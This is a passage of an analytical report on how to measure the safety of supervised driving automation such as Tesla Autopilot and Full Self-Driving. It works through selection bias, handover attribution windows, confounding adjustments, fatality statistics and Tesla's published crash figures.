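Selective use can also make the automation look worse than it is. Koopman cites anecdotes about drunk people using Full Self-Driving to get home. If many drunk or exhausted drivers do this, some of the most dangerous drivers on the road account for part of the miles driven with the system engaged, and a simple comparison could understate how much the automation helps everyone else.

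### Drivers and their cars

People who own cars with automation differ from drivers as a whole. In a 2018 survey that Goodall used, fewer than 1% of Tesla owners were aged 16 to 24, compared with 12% of licensed US drivers. In the naturalistic data, that age group had 1,413 severe or police-reportable crashes per 100 million miles, while drivers aged 40 to 54 had 501. A fleet with hardly any young drivers would have a lower crash rate than the national average even if its cars had no automation.

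Comparing Teslas only with other Teslas removes only some of this difference. Koopman divides the total Full Self-Driving mileage by the number of equipped US cars and gets about 2,200 miles per car over its life so far, so many owners must rarely or never use the system. Engaged miles come from the owners who paid for it and like it, while manual miles come from everybody. Koopman suspects that the paying owners are more mature drivers who live in more affluent places with better roads.

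The age of the car also matters, because newer cars are more likely to have emergency braking, the source of what Koopman and Widen call a "risk subsidy". In the studies that Cicchino reviews, emergency braking combined with a collision warning cuts rear-end crashes by up to half. The average vehicle on North American roads is 12.6 years old, according to Tesla.

Even cars of the same brand and age can differ in ways that are easy to overlook. Cicchino wanted to find out whether adaptive cruise control reduced rear-end crashes in BMWs, but the cars with adaptive cruise control also had a better emergency braking system. On some models, that system worked at all speeds, while the version on cars without adaptive cruise control worked only up to 35 mph. Cicchino could not separate the effects of the two features, so she dropped the rear-end analysis.

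### The moment of handover

Selection continues within a single trip, even when the driver, car and weather stay the same, because drivers take back control when they see trouble coming or dislike what the car is doing. *Takeover Context Matters* (Yang, McKerral and colleagues, 2023) studied 214 takeovers from Super Cruise and 525 from Autopilot in everyday driving, and sorted them by how the car moved over the next ten seconds. In over 60% of cases with each system, the car carried on at highway speed with little braking or steering. In nearly a quarter, the driver braked hard. The rest mostly happened in slow traffic and involved sharp acceleration or steering.

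The hard braking usually happened because an exit or slow traffic was ahead. When a highway exit followed within a minute of a Super Cruise driver taking over, it came an average of 14.5 seconds later if the driver braked, compared with 30 seconds if the takeover was uneventful. When there was no exit, the car typically slowed to about 18 mph within the minute after a takeover with braking, compared with 44 mph after an uneventful one. Manual highway driving therefore includes a disproportionate share of the exits and queues, while Super Cruise handles the steady cruising in between. Splitting the data by road type does not correct for this, because both kinds of driving happen on the same highway. Yang and colleagues followed only 16 drivers, all men, and did not measure crashes, so their study supports this explanation but does not show how much the effect distorts crash rates.

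Handover also creates disputes over which mode a crash belongs to, since the system may switch off just before impact. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) reports that in 16 crashes where Teslas hit emergency or road-maintenance vehicles, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact on average.

Analysts deal with this by counting a crash as automated if the system was on at any time within a set number of seconds before it. Tesla's attribution window is five seconds, and the Standing General Order's is 30. Koopman objects that drivers can take much longer than five seconds to respond to an unexpected danger.

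The choice can determine the result. Suppose drivers cover equal distances in each mode, 50 crashes clearly belong to each, and another 10 happen between five and 30 seconds after a handover.

30-second window: 60 ÷ 50 = 1.20

5-second window: 50 ÷ 60 = 0.83

Automation looks 20% more dangerous with one window and 17% safer with the other. Ten of the 110 crashes make this much difference because changing the window subtracts each of them from one count and adds it to the other.

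A longer window may include more crashes that the automation did not contribute to. In thirty seconds, a driver can switch the system off, leave the highway normally and run into a stopped car at the end of the ramp. That may be an ordinary human mistake, or the driver may still have been getting used to driving again. If the aim is to judge the driver and the automation together, there is a good case for a long window, since handing over safely is part of their joint task. But no window length separates the two explanations, so it is sensible to publish the results for several.

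The rule for counting crashes should also apply to miles. A car doing 60 mph covers half a mile in 30 seconds. If a crash in that half-mile counts as automated, the half-mile should too. Otherwise, the automated crash rate would include the crashes but not the miles in which they happened.

### How far a hidden condition can distort the ratio

An analyst can correct for road type if someone has recorded it. For a condition that nobody recorded, it is still possible to work out how much distortion it could cause. Suppose that some hard condition, such as heavy rain at night, makes a mile k times as risky as an easy one. It accounts for a share a of engaged miles and a share b of manual miles. Then:

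apparent ratio = true ratio × [1 + (k − 1)a] ÷ [1 + (k − 1)b]

The formula comes from dividing two weighted averages. If an easy manual mile has risk r, a hard one has risk kr, and a share b of manual miles are hard, then the average manual mile has risk (1 − b)r + bkr, which is r[1 + (k − 1)b]. The average risk of an engaged mile is the same expression with a, the share of engaged miles that are hard, in place of b, multiplied by the true ratio. Dividing the engaged average by the manual average cancels r.

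In the invented reversal, the hard condition was driving off the highway, with k = 3, a = 0.1 and b = 0.7. The bracketed terms are 1.2 and 2.4, so the observed ratio is 0.6, half the true ratio of 1.2. Much smaller imbalances also distort the comparison. If a condition five times as risky makes up 5% of engaged miles and 25% of manual ones, automation that has no effect will appear to prevent 40% of crashes. If the two shares are swapped, the same automation will appear to raise crashes by 67%.

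Epidemiologists have long used this equation. *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* (2015) credits it to Schlesselman and notes that the simple form assumes no interaction. For driving, this means that automation must change the risk by the same factor in hard conditions as in easy ones. That is doubtful, since a system might be excellent on a dry road and poor in a storm. Schlesselman's fuller version allows a different k for each group. Suppose a human alone and a driver with automation are equally safe in easy conditions, but hard conditions multiply the crash risk by three for the human alone and by six for the driver with automation. With the same shares of 5% and 25%, the apparent ratio is 1.25 ÷ 1.5, or 0.83. Automation appears 17% safer, even though it doubles the risk in hard conditions and makes no difference in easy ones.

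The calculation also works in reverse, to show how strong a hidden condition must be to explain away a result. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* describes a popular measure of this, the E-value, which VanderWeele and Ding introduced. For an apparent ratio below 1, the E-value is R + √(R × (R − 1)), where R is the inverse of the ratio. An apparent ratio of 0.6 gives an E-value of 2.7, so a hidden condition that was 2.7 times as risky would also have to be at least 2.7 times as common in manual miles as in engaged ones to account for the whole 40% reduction.

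Even this would be enough only if the condition were present in every manual mile. A hidden condition that covered a fifth of manual miles and no engaged miles would have to be 4.3 times as risky. Several milder conditions can together have the same effect, though, and the drivers who avoid using automation in the rain may also avoid using it in the dark.

### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to stratify, which means comparing the groups separately within each condition. In the invented example, this gives the correct ratio of 1.2 both on highways and on other roads. Stratifying works only for conditions that someone has measured, and Tesla concedes that differences may remain within its road classes. It also leaves fewer crashes in each comparison. Four road classes, four kinds of weather, three levels of light and five age groups make 240 combinations, many of which will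 have no serious crashes.

Standardisation combines the separate comparisons into a single figure by applying both groups' rates to the same mix of roads. If drivers with automation did 30% of their driving on highways, as drivers without it do, their death rate would be 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 1.8 = 1.44. That is 1.2 times the human rate of 1.20, the same ratio as in the separate comparisons, so automation no longer looks safer.

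The choice of mix makes no difference here because automation is 20% worse everywhere. When its effect varies by road, the choice can change whether automation appears safer or more dangerous than a human alone. Suppose the highway rate with automation were 0.4 instead of 0.6, making it 20% safer than a human alone on highways but still 20% worse elsewhere. Standardising to the engaged mix gives a ratio of 0.90, and standardising to the manual mix gives 1.15. Both are correct, but the first means that people benefit from the automation where they use it now, while the second means that extending it to the miles they now drive themselves would cause more deaths. Igelström and colleagues call these the effect in the treated and the effect in the untreated, respectively.

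Standardisation needs a separate rate for each condition. When a manufacturer publishes only an overall rate, outsiders have to use data on other drivers to estimate how rates differ between road types, as Goodall did for Autopilot, and assume that the same difference applies to the automation.

Matching pairs each engaged mile with a similar manual one, ideally by the same driver on the same road at the same hour. It discards miles that have no counterpart, so the result covers only the conditions in which people use both modes. Like the other adjustments, it doesn't correct for unmeasured differences. It can even add bias if analysts match on the wrong variables. *COSMOS-E*, a guide to reviewing observational studies, warns against matching on anything on the causal path from exposure to outcome. For example, if automation prevents crashes by keeping a longer gap to the car in front, matching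 engaged and manual miles on that gap would hide the benefit.

A more radical solution is to stop dividing miles by mode and compare cars with and without the feature over all their miles. There is then no need to decide how long after a handover a crash still counts against the automation, and any crashes caused by a loss of manual skill count against the feature, as they should. Researchers do something similar in randomised trials when they compare people by the treatment they were assigned, including those who never took it.

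Comparing owners' total crashes dilutes the effect of the automation. Suppose owners use it on miles that would otherwise produce 10% of their crashes, and it prevents 30% of those. Their total falls by only 3%, which is very hard to detect. Selection bias also remains, because people choose their cars. Comparing whole trips solves the handover problem in the same way, but drivers who pick the easy trips for automation bias the comparison again unless someone else decides which trips use it.

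Researchers can look for unmeasured bias with a negative control, which means repeating the analysis on an outcome that automation cannot affect. Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026) write in *Negative controls and how to use them* that, for a control to be valid, the exposure must not cause the outcome, and the outcome must share the sources of bias that worry the researcher. Cicchino's negative control was crashes on slow roads where drivers seldom engage the system. If cars with the feature also crash less there, something other than the automation is probably responsible.

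The second condition is harder to meet. Automation certainly doesn't cause damage to parked cars, for example, and that damage could reveal that owners with the feature live in quieter neighbourhoods, but not that they switch the system off in the rain. Few outcomes are good candidates when comparing engaged with manual miles, because almost every crash of a moving car might depend on how the automation was driving.

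A negative control that shows no difference does not prove that the comparison is fair. *Negative controls* notes that two biases in opposite directions can cancel out. For example, if cars with the feature had careful owners who also reported more of their minor crashes, the cars' crash rate on slow roads could look ordinary. The paper also notes that a positive result may come from measurement error instead of confounding.

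## What deaths per mile can and cannot show

Even without selection effects, a comparison of death rates needs enough deaths to distinguish a real difference from chance. A new system has very few, and the most famous claim that supervised automation saves lives was based on one death.

Joshua Brown died in Williston, Florida, on 7 May 2016, when his Tesla Model S drove under the trailer of a truck crossing the highway. Autopilot was on, and neither it nor Brown braked. In a statement that WRAL TechWire (2016) reprinted, Tesla called this the first known death in just over 130 million miles with Autopilot activated, compared with one every 94 million miles for all US vehicles and about one every 60 million worldwide. Tesla also made a claim about the driver and the automation together, saying that Autopilot, "when used in conjunction with driver oversight", gives a "statistically significant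 improvement in safety" over manual driving.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told a writer at Fortune (2016) to "do the bloody math". According to The Christian Science Monitor's *How safe is Tesla Autopilot?*, he said in the email that if everyone had Autopilot, it would save about half a million of the more than one million people killed on the world's roads each year. He presumably divided 60 by 130, which gives a death rate 54% below the world average.

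### One death in 130 million miles

One death in 130 million miles is 0.77 per 100 million, and one in 94 million is 1.06. The rate ratio is 0.72, so the death rate with Autopilot was 28% lower. (The Monitor's figure of "38 percent safer" is the increase in miles per death.)

Deaths come at irregular intervals even when the risk is constant. If a fleet is expected to have m deaths, the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, gives a chance of e^−m that it has none and m × e^−m that it has exactly one. At the national rate of one death per 94 million miles, 130 million miles should produce an average of 130 ÷ 94 = 1.38 deaths, so the chance of none is 25% and the chance of exactly one is 35%. Drivers with Autopilot who were only as safe as the national average would therefore have had a record at least this good, with no more than one death, 60% of the time.

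Tesla's claim of a "statistically significant" result cannot have come from these numbers. By convention, a result is significant if luck alone would produce it less than 5% of the time. Here, luck alone would have produced a record with no deaths 25% of the time.

A confidence interval shows which death rates are compatible with the data, here one death in 130 million miles. The lower end of the exact 95% interval is 0.025 expected deaths, the rate at which one or more deaths would have had a 2.5% chance. The upper end is 5.57 expected deaths, the rate at which one death or none would have had a 2.5% chance. Dividing both by 1.3 converts them to about 0.02 and 4.3 deaths per 100 million miles. Autopilot's death rate could therefore have been anywhere from about a fiftieth of the national average of 1.06 to four times that average.

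On the day of Tesla's statement, CleanTechnica's *1st Tesla Autopilot Fatality … After 130 Million Miles (Updates)* (2016) carried the objection that one event per 130 or 94 million miles was "not enough data to allow a meaningful statement". The Monitor then pointed out that a fatal Autopilot crash in China that January had not yet become public when Tesla made its claim. With that death and Musk's later figure of 222 million miles included, the rate was one death per 111 million miles, barely better than the national rate. The confidence interval was still 0.11 to 3.3 deaths per 100 million miles.

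The Monitor also describes a hypothetical case in which Brown had three passengers who died with him. The rate would have been one per 44 million miles, even though the driving was the same. People in the same car tend to die together, so the Poisson formula suits fatal crashes better than deaths, and an analyst with a small fleet should count crashes in both groups.

### Whose deaths count

Tesla's baseline also counted people outside cars, and the Monitor called comparing Brown's death with this total "apples-vs-aardvarks". According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026), 16% of those killed on US roads in 2016 were pedestrians and 14% were motorcyclists. Motorcyclists make up a large share because riding is so dangerous. NHTSA (2026) reports 28.00 deaths per 100 million miles for them in 2024, against 1.05 for people in passenger cars.

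The Monitor preferred an IIHS figure of 28 driver deaths per million vehicles per year for 2011-model cars and light trucks. At 12,000 miles a year per vehicle, that is one driver death every 428 million miles. The table compares Tesla's record with each baseline.

| Baseline | Miles per death | Expected deaths in 130 million miles | Rate ratio for Autopilot |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All road deaths, worldwide | 60 million | 2.17 | 0.46 |
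| All road deaths, United States | 94 million | 1.38 | 0.72 |
| Drivers of fairly new US cars and light trucks | 428 million | 0.30 | 3.3 |

Depending on the comparison rate, the same death makes Autopilot look more than twice as safe as the alternative or more than three times as dangerous. The comparison in the last row is no more conclusive than the others, since a fleet matching the IIHS rate would have about a 26% chance of at least one driver death in 130 million miles. The Monitor agreed that the Autopilot sample was too small for its own comparison to mean much.

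Counting only driver deaths leaves out the people a car hits, so a better baseline for a human plus automation would be every death in a crash that involved a passenger car. This would include a motorcyclist killed in a collision with a car but exclude one killed by hitting a tree.

### How many miles would be enough

The easiest case is a fleet with no deaths at all. If its true death rate is r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without a death is e^−rn. To be 95% confident that the rate is below r, n must be large enough to make that chance no more than 5%:

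e^−rn = 0.05, so n = 2.996 ÷ r, or about 3 ÷ r

This is sometimes called the rule of three. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, used an equivalent formula and the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives a requirement of 275 million miles without a death. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, so by June 2016 Autopilot had covered less than a third of the distance it needed.

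A fleet with half the human death rate would also probably fail this test, because it would have only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. A death within that distance therefore doesn't show that a company's cars are dangerous. If there are no deaths, the company can conclude only that its cars are probably no worse than average.

Showing a particular improvement takes much longer. Kalra and Paddock's formula is:

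miles = system's rate × [(1.645 + 0.842) ÷ (human rate − system's rate)]²

The 1.645 limits the chance of mistaking luck for an improvement to 5%. The 0.842 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. If the human rate is 1.09 per 100 million miles and the system's is 20% lower, at 0.872, the test needs 11.3 billion miles. Dropping the 0.842 cuts this to 5 billion, but the test would then miss a real 20% improvement half the time. Because the formula squares the difference between the rates, smaller improvements take far more miles to prove, with a 5% improvement needing 215 billion.

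The table gives the distances Kalra and Paddock calculated for deaths and for two more common outcomes, all at 95% confidence.

| What the miles must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no events | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below the human one, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

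A hundred prototypes driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and over 500 years to cover 11 billion. "Driving to Safety" therefore concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before selling them. That obstacle is much smaller for supervised automation already on sale. If a million owners each drove 11,000 miles with it on in a year, they would cover 11 billion miles.

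Even these distances are minimums, as Kalra and Paddock acknowledge, because they treat the human rate as known and fixed. NHTSA's figures show that it fell 20%, from 1.38 deaths per 100 million miles in 2021 to 1.10 in 2025. Comparing a system's 2025 miles with a 2021 baseline could therefore show the whole improvement in RAND's example even if the automation had no effect.

### Which human the pair should beat

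The national fatality rate averages over very different kinds of drivers. According to Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* (2026), 11,904 of the 39,254 US road deaths in 2024 involved an alcohol-impaired driver. Subtracting those deaths would lower that year's rate from 1.19 to about 0.83. This is only a rough estimate for sober driving, because some of those deaths would have happened even if the driver had been sober, and the calculation still includes the drunk drivers' miles. IIHS counts speeding as a factor in 29% of deaths, and many of those crashes presumably also involved alcohol.

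Seat belt use also affects deaths per mile, though it has nothing to do with how well anyone drives. IIHS reports that 91% of people in front seats wore seat belts in 2024, but at least 44% of the drivers who died in passenger vehicles did not. If nearly all of a car's owners buckle up, its death rate will be lower, with or without automation.

The average also spans very different roads. In 2016, the year of Tesla's claim, NHTSA's *Rural/Urban Traffic Fatalities* puts the rate at 1.93 deaths per 100 million miles in rural areas and 0.87 in urban ones. Rural motorways are safer than the rural figure suggests, because the most dangerous rural roads are the smaller ones. TRIP's *Rural Connections Report 2024* gives California's 2022 rate as 2.41 on rural roads other than interstates and 1.25 on all other roads. The pattern does not hold everywhere (Maryland's figures were 0.33 and 1.11), but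 it made the national rate easy to beat for a system that people used mainly on highways.

*Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2021) describes a vehicle that crashes at the average rate as "somewhere between drunk and sober". Goodall proposed a stricter baseline, the "model driver", who is sober, rested, attentive and cautious. To estimate how often such a driver crashes, he used in-car recordings of 3,500 drivers, the same data he later used in his Autopilot study. Model driving made up 18.7% of the sampled driving but only 12.3% of the crashes. The average crash rate is therefore about 1.5 times the model driver's, so a model driver crashes 33% less than average.

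Other benchmarks in Goodall's paper are more demanding. Liu, Yang and Xu surveyed 499 residents of Tianjin, China, and classed automated vehicles as a "tolerable" risk if 75–80% safer than human drivers and "broadly acceptable" if 99% safer. Goodall notes that the survey gave respondents US crash rates about a quarter of the true ones, which may have biased their answers. In another survey, most people wanted automated vehicles to be as safe as the top 5% of drivers. That standard is hard to turn into a rate because many people never crash, and a 99th-percentile standard might not allow a single crash.

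The next table shows how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to meet some of these targets, calculated from the 2025 US death rate with the zero-event rule.

| Target | Deaths per 100 million miles | Miles needed with no deaths |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average driver | 1.10 | 272 million |
| 20% safer, as in RAND's example | 0.88 | 340 million |
| Model driver, 33% safer | 0.73 | 410 million |
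| "Tolerable", 80% safer | 0.22 | 1.4 billion |
| "Broadly acceptable", 99% safer | 0.011 | 27 billion |

Goodall applies the 33% reduction to deaths as well as crashes, which is doubtful. The figure comes from a count of all crashes, including low-speed ones with no damage, and nearly all of the reduction comes from paying attention. Attentive drivers had 1,350 crashes per 100 million miles and sober drivers had 2,010, compared with 2,020 for all drivers. Removing drunk driving lowers this crash rate by half a percent, but drunk drivers are involved in 30% of deaths. A model driver may therefore be well over 33% less likely than the average driver to be in a fatal crash.

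Goodall also considers buses, which have trained drivers and regular inspections. Bus passengers die at about a twentieth of the rate of people in cars (0.015 against 0.28 deaths per 100 million person-miles). But buses kill 1.6 people outside the vehicle per 100 million vehicle-miles, twice as many as cars do. Per hour, buses kill slightly fewer people outside the vehicle than cars do, because buses are slower. Goodall recommends using both measures, since counting only miles makes vehicles that cruise along empty freeways look safer. Miles are still the better choice for a trip of fixed length, since going slower doesn't reduce the distance.

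The appropriate human baseline depends on who is making the comparison. A legislator who wants to know whether supervised automation saves lives should compare its users with those same people driving alone, however badly some of them drive. A careful driver deciding whether to switch it on should compare her driving with and without it. If she is Goodall's model driver, and she and the automation together only match the average crash rate, switching it on raises her chance of crashing by half. The model driver is more useful as a standard for robotaxis, because their passengers have no say in the driving and can reasonably expect at least the care of a sober, attentive human. It would be odd to credit supervised automation with eliminating drunk driving, because the person supervising it can still be drunk.

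### From a crash to a death

The death rate is the product of two things:

deaths per mile = crashes per mile × deaths per crash

The automation and its driver mostly influence crashes per mile, although braking before impact also makes a crash less deadly. Deaths per crash depend heavily on the car's structure, its airbags and what it hits. In Brown's crash, the trailer rode high and was sideways across the road, so its underside struck the windshield. Tesla thought the car's safety systems would probably have prevented serious injury if the car had hit the trailer's front or rear.

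Bryant Walker Smith, then an assistant professor at the University of South Carolina, called comparisons of Autopilot with the whole population "ludicrous on their face". One of his reasons, reported in Stanford CIS's *Tesla’s Dubious Claims About Autopilot’s Safety Record*, is that Teslas are large, expensive cars that protect people in a crash much better than most vehicles. If a car halves the chance that a crash is fatal but its automation causes 50% more crashes, deaths per mile fall by 25%. The manufacturer can then truthfully report fewer deaths per mile even though the automation makes driving more dangerous.

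Tesla later changed its measure, but this problem remained. By 2018 it cited one death per 320 million miles in cars equipped with Autopilot, against one per 86 million for conventional vehicles. AI Incident Database's *A Closer Inspection of Tesla's Autopilot Safety Statistics* (2018), a reposted article, explains that the Tesla figure covers every mile in those cars, whether Autopilot was on or off. The figure therefore includes crashes after a handover, but it still compares new Teslas with everyone else's cars, so Autopilot gets credit for the protection provided by the car's body.

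Medical care also affects the number of deaths per crash. Potter mentions research in which emergency blood transfusion programmes cut deaths among severe trauma patients by 37%. An ambulance service that adopts such a programme will lower the local road death rate without changing how anyone drives. This hardly matters for a national comparison over one year, but it could matter if a system's users live mainly near good hospitals.

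### Software changes faster than deaths accumulate

Tesla's 130 million miles were driven with more than one version of Autopilot. Fortune (2016) reported that the company had updated Autopilot and restricted some of its capabilities soon after launch, and planned to keep improving it. Tesla predicted that the probability of injury would keep falling as the software learned to handle rarer events. If so, the average over past miles was already out of date as an estimate of current risk.

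Splitting the data by software version does not solve the problem, because each version is replaced before there are enough deaths to measure its fatality rate. Suppose a fleet drives a billion miles a year and gets new software every three months. Each version covers 250 million miles, which would bring 2.75 deaths on average at the 2025 national rate. If an update halves the fatality rate, the average falls to 1.4, but about one time in three the safer version will still have at least as many deaths as the one it replaced.

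Pooling data across software versions gives a steadier fatality rate, but that rate describes past driving. It is a reasonable guide to the future if each update makes the software no worse and drivers supervise it no less well. Bainbridge argued that people supervise reliable machines less well, so the second condition may not hold.

### Counting less severe crashes instead

An obvious alternative is to count something more common than deaths. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle*, a system-safety mailing-list post replying to the RAND report, Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes, because self-driving cars will still have seat belts and airbags to keep crashes from becoming fatal. He read from RAND's graph that about a million miles would be enough to show a crash rate at least as good as a human's. A fleet of 100 cars could cover that distance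 in a year at 10,000 miles each. Goodall also recommends that developers and regulators start with crashes.

Comparing crash or injury rates works well for finding out who crashes less. Using those rates to estimate deaths requires assuming that deaths per crash or per injury stay the same, which isn't true even for ordinary traffic. The US injury rate was almost flat between 2022 and 2024, going from 75 to 74 per 100 million miles according to *Quick Facts 2024*, an NHTSA summary, while the death rate fell from 1.34 to 1.19. Deaths per injury fell by about 10% in those two years, so using injuries to track deaths would have missed nearly all of the improvement.

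Automation could shift the ratio further, because it changes which crashes happen as well as how many. Goodall warns that fewer low-risk crashes do not excuse an increase in severe ones, and that fewer deaths may not justify twice as many debilitating injuries. Counting only airbag crashes narrows the gap, but those data can have problems too. For example, Quality Control Systems Corporation's *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019) disputed NHTSA's finding that such crashes fell by almost 40% after Tesla introduced automatic steering.

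There is a good case for continuing to publish deaths per mile alongside more common outcomes, such as injuries and airbag crashes. Death is the harm people care most about, and the authorities count it more completely than any other. The more common outcomes can give an early estimate, which researchers can check against deaths once a system has covered billions of miles.

Death counts can also reveal a very dangerous system over far fewer miles than it takes to prove a modest improvement. If Autopilot had been five times as deadly as the national average, we would expect about seven deaths in 130 million miles, and the chance of one or none would have been under 1%. Tesla's figures therefore suggest that Autopilot was unlikely to be that dangerous, but they covered too few miles to show that it saved lives.

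## Manufacturers' data: automation on against automation off

Tesla publishes the most detailed crash figures for supervised automation. It counts crashes that deploy an airbag or another single-use restraint, which it now calls major collisions, and compares how often they happen per mile with the automation engaged and with manual driving. General Motors has released much less. Koopman cites a claim that drivers covered 700 million miles with its Super Cruise system without an at-fault crash, but this claim excludes every crash blamed on someone else.

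Over the years, Tesla has claimed that its systems are anywhere from about two to ten times as safe as the alternative. Much of that range comes from the choice of baseline.

### Autopilot's quarterly figures

From 2018, Tesla published quarterly figures for the average distance between crashes, separated into Autopilot, manual driving with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking, and manual driving without them. It did not give the number of crashes or miles, so outsiders could not calculate a confidence interval or compare driving on similar roads.

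For the last quarter of 2022, Tesla reported one crash per 4.85 million miles with Autopilot and one per 1.40 million without it, against a US average of one per 652,000. Teslas went 3.5 times as far between crashes with Autopilot as without it, and 7.4 times as far as the US average. The comparison with the US average means little, because one crash per 652,000 miles is close to the US rate for police-reported crashes of any severity (one per 532,000 miles in 2024), most of which don't fire an airbag.

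The 3.5 is also doubtful because Tesla reworded its categories in mid-2021 and, as Goodall points out, it is unclear how the old ones correspond to the new. Manual drivers with active safety features went 2.05 million miles between crashes in early 2021. The manual figure for late 2022 was 1.40 million, although Autopilot's figure had improved. If Tesla added older cars without active safety features to the manual group, that group's figure would have worsened even if nobody drove differently.

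### Goodall's reweighting

Goodall analysed the eleven quarters before that change, from mid-2018 to early 2021. On average, the crash rate with Autopilot was 43% below the rate for manual driving with active safety features. He wanted to know how much of this difference came from Autopilot's heavy use on freeways.

Tesla had not published separate crash rates for freeways, so he took a ratio from the recordings of 3,500 Americans, who had 2.01 times as many severe or police-reportable crashes per mile off freeways as on them. He assumed that 93% of driving with Autopilot and 30% of driving without it was on freeways, as in the 28-car study.

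In the first quarter of 2021, Autopilot users had 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles. If f is their rate on freeways, then:

0.93 × f + 0.07 × 2.01 × f = 23.9, so f = 22.3

Their rate on other roads is 2.01 times as high, or 44.9. Goodall then combined the two rates using the mix in the American recordings, which was 28% freeway:

0.28 × 22.3 + 0.72 × 44.9 = 38.6

The same steps raise the manual rate only slightly, from 48.8 to 49.5, because manual Tesla drivers already drove on nearly that mix of roads. Autopilot's advantage for the quarter shrinks from 51% to 22%. Over all eleven quarters it shrinks from 43% to 10%, and Autopilot had the higher adjusted rate in two of them.

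Goodall also adjusted for age. Tesla owners were mostly middle-aged or older, and adjusting to the ages of American drivers in general raised their crash rates by about 11%. The owners' ages came from a survey, so he had to apply the same correction to Autopilot and manual driving. The adjustment therefore affects comparisons with the public but not the comparison between Autopilot and manual driving.

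The weakest part of the method is the borrowed ratio of 2.01, because Goodall could not be sure that his category of crashes matched Tesla's. Tesla has since published figures for 2025 that give a much larger ratio. Its manually driven cars with active safety features had 3.5 times as many major collisions per mile off highways as on them. Using 3.5 in Goodall's formula turns Autopilot's 10% advantage into a crash rate about a third higher than for manual driving. Some of this change could come from a mismatch in definitions, since the 28-car study counted any road with a limit of at least 55 mph as a freeway and Tesla does not. But if manual drivers did 46% of their miles on highways, as Tesla reports for 2025, Autopilot's crash rate would still be roughly 15% higher than the manual rate.

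This calculation shows that differences in road type could account for all of Autopilot's early advantage. It does not prove that Autopilot was dangerous, because it combines data from different years, and the 28 cars were driven mostly around Boston.

### The "ten times safer" claim

In November 2025, Tesla published a report on Full Self-Driving (Supervised) that separated highways from other roads. Its headline claim was "7x fewer major collisions". According to Koopman, Tesla's figures for highways were 8.9 million miles per major collision with the system on, 5 million for Teslas driven manually with active safety features, and 1.5 million for the average US vehicle. On highways, the system therefore looks 5.9 times as safe as the average vehicle, but only 1.8 times as safe as a similar Tesla with the system off. Koopman argued that 1.8 was the relevant figure for anyone deciding whether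 to switch the system on, and that even this figure was unreliable.

Tesla's executives have cited larger numbers. According to a May 2026 Reuters report, the chief financial officer said in July 2025 that the system made a car ten times safer, and the chair of the board repeated this at the shareholders' meeting that November. At the same meeting, Musk used a chart to claim 85% fewer crashes.

Reuters examined the method behind the claims and asked 11 traffic-safety researchers to review it. Ten called the result misleading marketing. Tesla's main error was comparing its own airbag crashes with federal data on all crashes in which a vehicle was towed. Many crashes that need a tow truck are too mild to fire an airbag. Reuters calculated that this mismatch alone inflated the safety claim threefold, and noted that Tesla could have counted only airbag crashes in the same federal data. Tesla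 also compared its fairly new cars with a much older national fleet.

Koopman gives Tesla's US baselines as one major collision per 1.5 million miles on highways and one per 505,000 miles elsewhere. If the threefold error is the same on both kinds of road, the corrected baselines are about 4.5 million and 1.5 million miles. Manually driven Teslas with active safety features went 4.7 million and 1.3 million miles between major collisions in 2025. By this rough estimate, they deploy airbags about as often as the average American car, despite being newer. Tesla's definition of a major collision also counts the deployment of other restraints, which may partly explain why their rate isn't lower.

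### Working through the 2026 dashboard

The online dashboard Tesla prepared for its European application is far more useful than any of its earlier reports, because it gives the numbers of collisions and miles for each class of road. The collision data cover North America from January to October 2025 and include only Full Self-Driving cars with the newer Hardware 4 computer.

| Group | Major collisions | Million miles | Collisions per million miles |
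|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full Self-Driving (Supervised) on | 382 | 1,912 | 0.20 |
| Manual, with active safety features | 12,668 | 24,990 | 0.51 |
| Manual, older cars without them | 189 | 161 | 1.18 |

Before any adjustment, Teslas using Full Self-Driving have 5.9 times fewer major collisions per mile than older Teslas driven manually, and 2.5 times fewer than manually driven Teslas with active safety features. Tesla describes the older cars, mainly early Model S and Model X vehicles, as the best stand-in for the average vehicle on the road. However, when people drive both manually, the cars with active safety features have 2.3 times fewer major collisions per mile than the older ones, so that part of the 5.9-fold difference is not due to Full Self-Driving.

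The dashboard data also let us standardise the comparison by road type without the borrowed ratio that Goodall needed. The next table multiplies the manual collision rate on each class of road by the miles driven there with the system on, which gives the number of collisions to expect if those miles had been as risky as manual ones. Arterials are main through roads, urban collectors are important roads within towns, and local access roads are mostly residential or service roads.

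| Road class | Engaged miles (millions) | Manual collisions per million miles | Expected collisions | Actual collisions | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Highway | 1,206.0 | 0.213 | 256.9 | 142 | 0.55 |
| Arterial | 201.4 | 0.459 | 92.5 | 29 | 0.31 |
| Urban collector | 422.6 | 0.760 | 321.1 | 162 | 0.50 |
| Local access | 82.1 | 0.999 | 82.1 | 49 | 0.60 |
| All | 1,912.1 | | 752.5 | 382 | 0.51 |

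Standardising reduces the advantage from 2.5 times to 2.0 (752.5 ÷ 382). The original advantage of 5.9 times is therefore the product of three factors: about 2.3 for comparing newer cars with older ones, 1.3 for driving on easier roads, and 2.0 for everything else, including any benefit of the automation.

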